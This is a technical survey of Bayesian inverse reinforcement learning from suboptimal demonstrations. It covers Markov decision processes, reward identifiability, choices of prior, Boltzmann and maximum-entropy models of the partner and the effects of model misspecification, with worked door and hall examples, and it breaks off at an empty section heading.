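# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with suboptimal demonstrations, from passive observation to interaction

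## Markov decision processes and learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they behave. A program watches a person drive, cook or walk through a building, and looks for a reward function under which the person's behaviour makes sense. A reward function assigns each situation a number that measures how desirable it is. The Bayesian form gives each candidate reward function a probability, so it can represent uncertainty about the answer and allow for the person's mistakes. In most work the program only watches, but in some later work it acts in the same environment as the person, so the person's behaviour depends partly on what the program does.

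The learner is the agent that does not know the reward function. The partner, usually a person, is the agent that knows it. A demonstration is any behaviour of the partner that the learner uses as evidence. Many papers call the partner the expert, although many partners are less skilled than that word implies.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) separates two common reasons for wanting the reward function. In reward learning, the reward is of interest in itself, as in models of animal behaviour or of an opponent at poker. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is for the learner to do the task too. An apprentice could copy the partner's actions, but these are of little use once the environment changes, whereas a learner that has the reward function can plan afresh. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026)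 starts from a further, practical reason, which is that writing human preferences down by hand is often infeasible.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose consequences depend partly on chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Some authors attach rewards to states and others to state-action pairs. Ramachandran and Amir use states alone, because observed behaviour usually gives little information about the worth of particular actions and they want to avoid overfitting.

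A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy in a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from following the policy from that state, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. A small γ therefore describes an impatient agent. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) point out in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* that discounting by γ is equivalent to an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step.

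The Bellman equation breaks this long sum into the present and everything after it. With rewards on states it is

V(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and π(s) is the action the policy takes. In words, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted average worth of wherever the agent goes next. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

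Q*(s, a) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A policy is optimal if in every state it takes only actions with the highest Q*.

Suppose a person stands in a hall. One step to the left is a bench with reward 0.5. One step to the right is a corridor, and one step further is a kitchen with reward 1. The hall and the corridor have reward 0, and the episode ends when the person reaches the bench or the kitchen. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so Q*(hall, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while Q*(hall, left) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The person should go right. With γ = 0.4, the values are 0.16 for right and 0.20 for left, so the person should go left. The reward function is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees the person choose the bench cannot conclude that they prefer it to the kitchen without knowing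 how patient they are.

### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward r given the partner's behaviour and the rest of the Markov decision process. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem in roughly this form, asking for the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Bajgar and colleagues trace essentially the same problem, known in control theory as inverse optimal control, to Kalman in 1964.

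Two years after Russell's abstract came the first algorithms, in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their starting point was an exact description of all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and it follows from the Bellman equation in a few lines. Write the rewards and values as vectors with one entry per state, and write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the partner's policy. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Now let the partner deviate for a single step by taking some other action a, with transition matrix P_a. The partner's policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation leads to better states on average, that is, when

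(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r ≥ 0

in every state and for every action a. These are linear inequalities in r, which a computer can check or solve easily. The trouble is how many reward functions satisfy them.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the ambiguity by its causes. The simplest is that a constant reward, which attributes no preferences to the partner, is consistent with any behaviour. If every state is worth the same, every policy is optimal, including the partner's. With r = 0, for example, the inequalities reduce to 0 ≥ 0 whatever the partner did.

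A second cause is the choice of units. Multiplying r by a positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, and adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. Neither change affects the ranking of policies. Amin and Singh prove both facts for discounted problems that run forever, and they regard this part of the ambiguity as superficial.

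The proof requires the process to go on forever. In the hall with γ = 0.4, sitting on the bench is worth 0.20 and walking to the kitchen is worth 0.16. If we add 1 to the reward of every state and rewards still stop on arrival, the bench is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6 and the kitchen 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 1.72. Walking to the kitchen becomes optimal because the longer route collects the bonus once more. If the person kept collecting the bonus after arriving, both totals would rise by the same amount and sitting on the bench would remain optimal.

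A more serious ambiguity remains. Two substantively different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in the one environment where the learner has watched the partner, and more data from that environment do not help to distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine that reward up to a constant if the partner's policy is optimal apart from a particular kind of randomness (entropy regularisation).

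Ng and Russell used a margin rule to choose one reward function from the set. The rule favours rewards that make the partner's policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which excludes the constant reward because its margin is zero. It is still a convention for choosing among rewards that fit the data equally well, and the partner's actual reward may not have the largest margin.

### The three-door example

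A very small problem makes these points easier to check by hand. Kleine Büning and colleagues describe a maze in which a person tries to reach a target while the learner, who doesn't know where the target is, unlocks doors to help. Our smaller version is a single room with three exits, A, B and C. A robot (the learner) opens two of the doors. A person (the partner) sees which two are open and walks through one of them, which ends the episode. The person knows what each door is worth to the two of them. The robot doesn't, and considers three possibilities for these values equally likely.

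| Hypothesis | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| H3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Under H1 only door A is rewarding, under H2 doors A and C are equally rewarding, and under H3 only door B is rewarding. Because the person makes one choice per episode, the number in the table is already the optimal action value of walking through that door, and no planning or discounting is needed. H1 and H2 differ substantively, since no rescaling or shift turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1). But if the robot always opens A and B, a person who never errs will walk through A under both H1 and H2.

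### Suboptimal demonstrations

Everything so far assumes that the partner behaves optimally, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) names as the key assumption of the original problem. A demonstration is suboptimal if at least one of its actions has a lower Q* than another action available in the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists limited skill, scarce resources and corrupted data as sources of such demonstrations. It measures how bad they are by the suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable discounted reward minus the discounted reward that the partner's behaviour earns.

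Whether an action is a mistake depends on the reward function, which the learner doesn't know. Walking through B when A is open is a mistake under H1 but the right choice under H3. The learner therefore cannot discard the mistakes first and then infer the reward from the remaining actions.

Suppose the robot opens A and B on ten occasions, and the person walks through A nine times and B once, perhaps because they were distracted. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour rules out H1 and H2 because of the single walk through B, and H3 because of the other nine, so no hypothesis is left. If it considers all possible values of the doors, only those in which A and B are worth exactly the same fit the data, and equal values do not explain the nine-to-one preference for A. In larger problems too, each slip adds inequalities that the true reward does not satisfy, until the only rewards left may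 be the constant one and a few others that are nearly as uninformative. With less data the outcome can be worse, because there may be no contradiction to reveal the error. If the robot had seen only the walk through B, it would have been certain of H3.

A margin rule does not fix this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes margin methods as requiring the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, and cites noisy and sometimes suboptimal demonstrations as one reason researchers turned to probabilistic methods.

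Kim and colleagues keep the inequalities but loosen them, accepting every reward function under which the partner's suboptimality gap is no larger than a stated bound. In the ten walks, the person loses 0.1 per walk on average under H1 and H2, and 0.9 under H3. A bound of 0.2 would keep H1 and H2 and discard H3, which seems right, but a bound of 0.05 would discard all three. Someone has to choose the bound before the learner knows the reward. The constant reward also satisfies any bound, so the method needs a further rule to exclude it.

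### Bayes' rule

The probabilistic treatment replaces the question of whether a reward function permits the observed behaviour with the question of how probable it makes that behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function after a demonstration is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the demonstration if that reward function were the true one:

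P(r | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | r) × P(r).

P(r) is the prior, and the result is the posterior. The middle factor, the likelihood, needs a model of how the partner behaves. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but every action has nonzero probability. One walk through B then counts against H1 and H2 without eliminating them, and nine walks through A can outweigh it.

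This model also makes a constant reward a poor explanation of consistent choices. A partner with nothing to gain chooses at random, so under a constant reward, ten walks in a row through A when both A and B are open have a probability of about one in a thousand. Other ambiguity remains. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that a whole set of reward functions fits the partner's policy, whether one models the partner as optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or optimal with an entropy term. A posterior can at least spread its probability over that set, whereas an algorithm that returns a single reward has to pick one member of it.

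Kim and colleagues object to likelihoods in general, because fitting by maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the partner does often, even by mistake. They construct datasets on which a standard maximum-entropy estimator keeps a fixed error while the guarantee for their own method becomes arbitrarily tight. Their proof covers only estimators that return a single reward function, on data built for the purpose, and their guarantee requires the stated bounds to be true. But the worry also applies to a posterior, because its accuracy depends on the model of the partner's mistakes.

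Ramachandran and Amir formulated the Bayesian version in 2007. Their learner assumes that its partner is trying to maximise reward (and is not, say, exploring at random) and that the partner's policy stays fixed over time. The partner can make mistakes, and the learner doesn't need to know its complete policy. They tested the learner against Ng and Russell's algorithm on randomly generated decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states, with two kinds of simulated partner. One had learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian learner's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards, and the policies derived from them lost less value. Neither partner's mistakes fit the learner's model, which makes the result more persuasive, though both partners were programs whose errors were fairly mild. The learner's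 prior was also wrong, since it treated all rewards within a range as equally likely, while the true ones came from a bell curve.

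## The prior over reward functions

In the three-door example, the prior consists of three numbers, one for each hypothesis. In most problems the possible rewards form a continuum, and the learner's designer must decide which quantities are unknown and which values are plausible.

### Unknown quantities

The most general reward function has one unknown for every state-action pair. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this form and treat reward functions with fewer unknowns as special cases. One unknown per state is a common simplification, and sometimes far fewer are enough. In one of their test environments, a grid with patches of mud, water and lava, the learner already knows the rewards of the goal and of ordinary squares, which leaves three unknowns, one for each type of obstacle.

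A related choice is to describe each state by a list of features φ₁(s), …, φ_d(s), such as whether the nearest object is red, and to write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

When the reward is defined by weights on state features, the prior is over those weights. In a gridworld, evidence about one lava square then applies to all the others, so the learner needs less data. However, two states with the same features must have the same reward. If a person avoids a square for a reason that no feature records, the learner cannot infer that reason from any amount of data.

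### Standard families

| Prior | Possible rewards | Typical reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a box | Any value between two limits | Values spread evenly over the range |
| Gaussian | Any number | Mostly moderate values, almost no extreme ones |
| Laplace | Any number | Mostly values near zero, a few large ones |
| Beta, both parameters below 1 | Between zero and a maximum | Values near one end of the range or the other |
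| Uniform on the simplex | Non-negative, summing to one | Many small shares, and no large one if there are many states |

The learner usually treats the rewards of different states as independent, except when they are constrained to the simplex. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues use a uniform prior from −100 to 0 for the reward of each obstacle type in some grids, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero for the reward of each state in others.

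The Gaussian and Laplace priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to rewards far from zero. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of the reward, while the logarithm of the Laplace density falls in proportion to the reward's absolute value. A reward at least five standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 6 in ten million under a Gaussian prior and about 8 in ten thousand under a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior therefore suits sparse problems, in which a few states have large rewards or penalties and the rest have rewards close to zero.

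A Beta prior suits problems in which each state either is a goal or isn't. With both parameters at 1, it is the uniform prior, under which a tenth of the states have rewards in the top tenth of the range. With both at ½, about a fifth of the states have rewards in the top tenth and another fifth in the bottom tenth. Lowering only the first parameter makes goals rarer.

### Why "uniform" is not neutral

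Kleine Büning and colleagues give their learner a uniform prior on the simplex, the set of reward functions that are non-negative and sum to one. A change of units brings any reward function into this set. The prior makes all reward functions in the set equally probable, but it still carries assumptions about individual states, because the share of the reward that a single state holds is far from uniformly distributed.

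Suppose a given state holds more than a share t. After we set aside t for that state, the states can divide the remaining 1 − t in any way, so these reward functions form a copy of the simplex with every length shrunk by the factor 1 − t. A simplex for N states has N − 1 dimensions, so its volume shrinks by the factor (1 − t)^(N−1), which is the probability that the state holds more than t. With three doors and t = ½, the probability is ¼ for each door. Only one door can hold more than half, so the probability that some door does is ¾.

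With many states, however, the prior almost never gives any one state a large share of the total reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues test their learner on a maze of 49 squares with three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. Because the state also records which rewards remain, there are 49 × 8 = 392 states. The probability that a given state holds more than a tenth of the total is 0.9³⁹¹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the probability that at least one of the 392 states does is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The largest share is 1.7 per cent on average.

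The true reward function is of this improbable kind. Each of the three rewards appears in four states, one for each combination of the other two being present or gone, so the total is 4 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 24. A state with the reward of 3 has 3/24, or one eighth, of the total.

The learner's estimate nevertheless improved as it saw more episodes. One reason may be that a reward function needn't be so peaked to produce the right behaviour. The door values (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) also sum to one and rank the doors as H1 does, but with smaller differences. With these values, a partner would behave identically if it had a higher inverse temperature β, which sets how reliably it picks better actions.

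*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a Dirichlet prior, which is uniform on the simplex when every parameter equals 1. With every parameter at 0.01, a 392-state problem has on average about three states with more than a tenth of the reward each. A learner could also treat every placement of rewards of 1, 2 and 3 on different squares of the maze as equally probable. There are 49 × 48 × 47 = 110,544 such placements, so the true one has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. This prior is also uniform, but it gives no probability to a maze with a fourth reward.

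### Several partners or several goals

Demonstrations often come from several people, or from one person who has different goals on different days. Fitting one reward function to all the demonstrations may produce one that fits nobody, while fitting each person separately means starting afresh with every new person. A hierarchical prior is a compromise that treats each person's reward function as a draw from a population distribution. That distribution is also unknown, so it has its own prior, called the hyperprior.

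Suppose every visitor to the three-door room prefers either A or B, and the robot considers every proportion of visitors who prefer A equally probable. Eight of the first ten visitors clearly prefer A. The probability that the next visitor prefers A is then (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. It would be 0.5 if the robot treated visitors separately, and close to 1 if it assumed they all wanted the same thing.

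In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) placed a joint prior on one partner's reward function and policy, which later work built on. They gave each reward an independent uniform prior and put a further prior on the inverse temperature. Each experiment used 100 random environments with a simulated noisy partner in each. Their basic method inferred the rewards and derived policies from them that consistently lost less value than the partner's own policy, even when the partner was nearly optimal. The test conditions were favourable, since the simulated partner followed the assumed model of behaviour and the true rewards came from the same Beta family as the prior.

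Their version of Ramachandran and Amir's method did worse, which they attributed to its "very restrictive prior". It may also be that the search hardly moved from its starting point, which would produce the same results even under a good prior. They started the method from the answer of Ng and Russell's algorithm, found the starting point to be the most crucial factor, and saw only a small improvement on it.

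In their multitask paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf added the hierarchical level. They drew 20 reward functions from a common but unknown population and gave the learner one 50-step demonstration for each. The single-reward model did better than the partners, and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model improved, while the single-reward model slowly got worse because it had to fit one reward function to all the demonstrations. The population had the form that the hierarchical prior assumes, so the experiment shows how much a correct hierarchy can improve performance, but it doesn't test how much a wrong one would reduce performance.

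The same paper offers another way to specify a prior, which it describes as more natural than a formula for the partner's mistakes. For every ε, the user states the probability that the partner's policy loses less than ε. The learner then spreads the probability for each ε over the reward functions under which the observed policy meets that bound. This replaces the single fixed bound that Kim and colleagues' method needs with a distribution over bounds.

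In the ten walks with A and B open, the person lost 0.1 per walk under H1 and H2 and 0.9 under H3. We treat the observed choice frequencies as the person's policy, give the bound ε an exponential prior with mean 0.2, and exclude bounds too tight for any hypothesis to meet. H3 meets only bounds above 0.9, which have a probability of e⁻⁴, about 0.018, after this exclusion. The three hypotheses share that probability equally, so H3's final probability is about 0.006.

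### An unknown number of reward functions

The hierarchical models above still require the learner to know which demonstrations belong together. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, remove this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of sorting demonstrations into any number of groups, each with its own reward function. After n demonstrations have been assigned, the next one joins a group of size k with probability k/(n + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(n + α), so a larger α makes new groups more likely. To assign a demonstration, the learner combines these prior probabilities with how well each group's reward function explains it. Choi and Kim report that their method outperformed earlier ones in their experiments. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar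 mixture for a different purpose, splitting the observations into groups that simple reward functions can explain, so that the learner need not search for one complicated function that explains them all.

The prior does not fix the number of groups, but it makes some numbers more likely than others. For 20 demonstrations, it gives an average of 8.5 groups with α = 5 and 3.6 with α = 1. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) reports a test with ten demonstrations from a simulated partner who likes red objects and ten from one who likes blue. It scores the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random one. With α = 5 and 500 sampling passes over the data, the learner found two groups and scored 1.000. With 300 passes it found three groups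 and scored 0.458, and α = 1 and α = 3 gave the same result. Raising α to 7 gave four groups and a score of 0.667. A run of 100 passes had scored 0.800, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Despite the perfect sorting, the recovered rewards were inaccurate. After scaling all weight vectors to length one, Katupilla and Lakshminath measured an average distance of 1.355 between the true weights and the nearest recovered ones. This is close to 1.414, the distance between two perpendicular vectors of that length, and is hard to reconcile with their statement that the sampler recovered the important weights accurately. A baseline that fits a single reward function to everyone had a smaller error, 1.194.

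Three types of partner were harder to separate, with scores of 0.48 to 0.58, and values of α from 5 to 15 did not help. The first grid had no blue objects, so the partner who liked blue could show only a dislike of red. In a second grid with all three colours, the routes of two types still overlapped too much. When Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the work among 16 processors, the score fell to 0.035. They attribute the drop to the step that merges the processors' results, which counted slightly different copies of one group as separate groups.

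### The dispute over the prior's influence

A standing objection to the Bayesian method is that when the data cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, their relative probability depends entirely on the prior. If the robot always opens A and B, each walk is equally probable under H1 and H2, so the robot learns nothing about door C and the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities never changes. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for the two will still have them after a million walks, and one that starts at six to one in favour of H1 will stay at six to one.

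Defenders reply that methods which return a single reward function also depend on a choice of prior, but leave it implicit. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier algorithms amount to picking the reward function with the highest posterior probability under some prior. For example, Ng and Russell's algorithm, as described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, subtracts a penalty λ Σ|r(s)| to favour reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. Subtracting this penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding the logarithm of a Laplace prior with scale b = 1/λ, so tuning λ sets the prior's width.

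The reply is sound, but a visible assumption can still be wrong, and users can lose sight of it again when they average over reward functions. If H1 and H2 each have probability ½, the average reward function is (1, 0, 0.5), which matches neither and hides that C is worth either nothing or as much as A. Repeating the inference under a second prior is a more useful safeguard, because the data alone do not determine any conclusion that changes.

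Where the data do bear on a question, the prior's influence fades quickly. Suppose the person takes the better door nine times in ten. Each walk through A then multiplies the odds of H1 against H3 by nine, and each walk through B divides them by nine. After nine walks through A and one through B, the odds have grown by a factor of 9⁸, about 43 million, which would overturn a prior of a million to one against H1. Data can overcome even the tiny prior probabilities on the simplex. If a peaked reward function makes each of the partner's moves nearly certain, and the alternatives make four moves equally probable, 26 moves outweigh prior odds of 2 × 10¹⁵ to one against it.

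Two kinds of prior influence never fade. A reward function with prior probability zero stays at zero, and reward functions that make all the data equally probable keep their relative probabilities, as H1 and H2 do. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that when the partner is optimal, the second case always includes reward functions that differ only in their units, even if the learner can change the environment between episodes. If we ignore ties between actions, the posterior for an optimal partner is the prior with the refuted reward functions removed.

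A learner that only needs a good policy can tolerate much of this. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations a learner needs to find a policy that, with high posterior probability, loses less than a chosen amount of value. The bound is finite for every prior because the learner only has to settle finitely many comparisons between actions. It applies to a learner that knows β and can request a demonstration from any state. In their 10 × 10 grids, the method that targets the policy lost no value after 50 requests. But the true rewards in those experiments came from the learner's own prior, and the guarantee is stated in terms of the learner's posterior, so neither result shows how well the learner does when its prior is badly wrong.

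A change in the environment can make an unsettled question matter again. While A and B are both open, it makes no difference to the robot whether H1 or H2 is true. Suppose door A then jams, and opening C takes effort worth 0.3. Opening C is worthwhile only if H2 has a probability above 0.3. The robot that began with equal probabilities should therefore open it, and the one that began at six to one in favour of H1 should not, although both have watched the same million walks.

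## The noisy model of the partner's behaviour

Most Bayesian learners calculate the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann model, which Bajgar and colleagues still treat as standard in 2026. Under this model, the partner is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. People's real mistakes do not always follow this pattern, and researchers disagree about how badly the mismatch can distort the learner's inferences.

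### The Boltzmann model

A Boltzmann-rational partner takes action a in state s with probability

π²(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. The inverse temperature β is zero or positive. At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another gives exp(β × the difference in their values), so the odds between two actions depend only on β and on how far apart the actions are in value.

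Suppose H1 is true and the robot opens door A, worth 1, and door B, worth 0. At β = 2, the person walks through A with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. At β = 1 the probability is 0.731, and at β = 5 it is 0.993. A person who takes the better door nine times in ten has β = ln 9, or about 2.2.

At β = 2, each walk through A multiplies the odds of H1 against H3 by e², about 7.4, and each walk through B divides them by the same number.

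The probability of a mistake also depends on how many alternatives there are. If the robot opened all three doors under H1, the same person would choose A with probability e²/(e² + 2) = 0.787, because there would be two worthless doors to choose by mistake. The odds of A against B would still be 7.4 to one. The central assumption of Luce's 1959 theory of choice, the usual reference for the model in economics, is that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used the model to explain how people infer the goals of others from their movements. Ramachandran and Amir based their likelihood on the same model in 2007.

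Kleine Büning and colleagues use the same formula when the learner acts too, but they calculate Q* for the environment that the learner's policy creates. So in the three-door room, the person compares only the doors the robot has opened.

Because Q* is the value of acting optimally afterwards, a Boltzmann-rational partner plans as though it will make no further mistakes. It also knows how the environment works and is not trying to teach the learner. Later sections drop the last two assumptions.

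### Related models

An ε-greedy partner takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all available actions. Suppose all three doors are open and are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.

| Partner | Door worth 1 | Door worth 0.9 | Door worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 0.867 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.512 | 0.419 | 0.069 |

Both noisy partners walk through the worthless door about 7 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann partner takes the second-best door six times as often as the worthless one, because that mistake loses little reward, whereas the ε-greedy partner takes the two equally often. An observer can therefore tell from how often an ε-greedy partner takes each door which one is best, but not by how much. A learner that wrongly applied the Boltzmann model to this partner would identify the best door but conclude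 that the other two are equally bad.

Maximum-entropy models differ from the Boltzmann model in how the partner plans ahead. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) looked for the policy that matches certain averages of the observed behaviour, such as how often the partner crosses mud, and is otherwise as random as possible. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, set out the equations of the later version, which Ziebart developed in 2010. In these equations "soft" values replace the optimal ones:

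Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The partner takes action a with probability exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). The logarithm of the sum is larger than the highest Q_soft(s, a) and grows with the number of actions, so this partner values having many options.

The two models can predict opposite behaviour. Suppose a corridor on the left leads to one exit worth 1, a corridor on the right leads to ten exits worth 0.5 each, and there is no discounting. A Boltzmann partner with β = 1 compares 1 with 0.5 and goes left 62 per cent of the time. A maximum-entropy partner gives the right-hand corridor a soft value of 0.5 + ln 10, about 2.8, and goes right 86 per cent of the time.

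The two models coincide when there is only one choice to make, as in the three-door room, which may be why many authors call both "Boltzmann". *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses the name for a third version, in which the partner allows for its own later mistakes. At β = 2, a room with exits worth 1 and 0 is worth 1 to the partner defined at the start of this section, 0.88 to the partner in *Human irrationality*, and 1.06 to a maximum-entropy partner.

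The models so far describe a single partner. Beliaev and Pedarsani give each demonstrator i a separate inverse temperature βᵢ and a separate error eᵢ. They assume that everyone pursues the same reward function r, but that person i acts on r + eᵢ. Person i may therefore choose badly because they are careless (low βᵢ) or because they are mistaken about what is good (large eᵢ). The hierarchical priors in the previous section instead allow people to have different reward functions.

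Beliaev and Pedarsani's learner estimates r, the errors and the inverse temperatures together by maximum likelihood. When it updates r, it weights each person's data by βᵢ, so more consistent demonstrators have more influence. They report that the method did well against other methods on simulated and human data. However, the likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(r + eᵢ), which stay the same if any function is added to r and subtracted from every eᵢ. If all the demonstrators share a mistake, the learner therefore cannot detect it from their behaviour alone.

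### Inverse temperature and the scale of the reward

A similar ambiguity arises with one partner. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q* by c, and dividing β by c cancels the change. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences who makes many mistakes from a person with weaker preferences who chooses more carefully.

The simplex prior requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which seems to fix the scale. It doesn't. With N states, for any λ between 0 and 1, the pairs

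(r, β) and (λr + (1 − λ)/N, β/λ)

have identical likelihoods. The second reward function is still non-negative, and its sum is λ + (1 − λ) = 1. Adding (1 − λ)/N to every state raises the values of all actions equally, so the addition cancels in the Boltzmann formula. Multiplying by λ shrinks the differences between actions, and dividing β by λ restores their effect. The argument holds when the process goes on forever, and also in the three-door room, where every episode collects exactly one reward.

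With λ = 0.4, for example, the values (1, 0, 0) and β = 2 become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and β = 5. The gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0.4, but β times the gap is 2 in both cases, so the person chooses A over B with probability 0.881 in both.

A designer can also require the lowest reward to be zero, which leaves only one member of each such family. But this is a choice of units and doesn't show how much the person cares. If β is unknown, the relative probabilities of the members of a family depend entirely on the prior.

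A wrong β is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with unlimited data and a wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, as long as the rest of the Boltzmann model is true. A wrong β causes problems when the learner has to compare the inferred reward with something measured in other units.

Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1 and the person's β is 1, so they choose A 73 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 2, and considers all possible door values, infers a gap of 0.5, since 2 × 0.5 = 1 × 1. One day the room can have only one open door, and B is already open. Switching to A would take the robot effort that counts as a loss of 0.7 on the same scale. The net gain from switching would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but the robot calculates 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and wrongly declines to help.

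The theorem does not cover this case, because the robot knew the penalty for its effort in advance. If it had inferred that penalty from the person's behaviour too, it would have halved it to 0.35 and made the right decision. Assuming too low a β causes the opposite mistake. With a true β of 2 and an assumed β of 1, the robot infers a gap of 2 and would accept an effort penalty of up to twice what the better door is worth.

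### Systematic mistakes

Even with the wrong β, the learner still assumes that its partner is more likely to choose better actions. Many human errors violate this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people deviate from rationality systematically, through biases, limited planning, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as an independent random error, so a repeated mistake looks like strong evidence of a preference.

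Suppose H1 is true, but the person goes through B on seven of ten walks because it is nearer and they are not paying attention. A robot that assumes β = 2 then multiplies the odds of H3 against H1 by e⁸, about 3,000, and the probability of H1 falls from one third to about 0.0003. More walks in the same proportion would make the robot more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which of these errors a learner can tolerate. They suppose that the partner's behaviour follows one model while the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true. They then ask whether this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

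A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error in its model. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies whenever the partner takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. This condition covers the ε-greedy partner but not the person who habitually walks through B. To rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann learner can be wrong only about β, and a maximum-entropy learner can be wrong only about the amount of randomness in the partner's behaviour.

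Under nearly any natural model of behaviour, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can infer a reward with a different optimal policy. In the hall with the bench and the kitchen, a person with γ = 0.4 values the bench at 0.20 and the kitchen at 0.16. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9, knows β, and knows that the kitchen has a reward of 1. To reproduce the gap of 0.04, it must set the bench's reward to about 0.94 instead of the true 0.5. If it then planned with γ = 0.9, it would sit on the bench, but with the true reward it would go to the kitchen.

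### How sensitive the inference is

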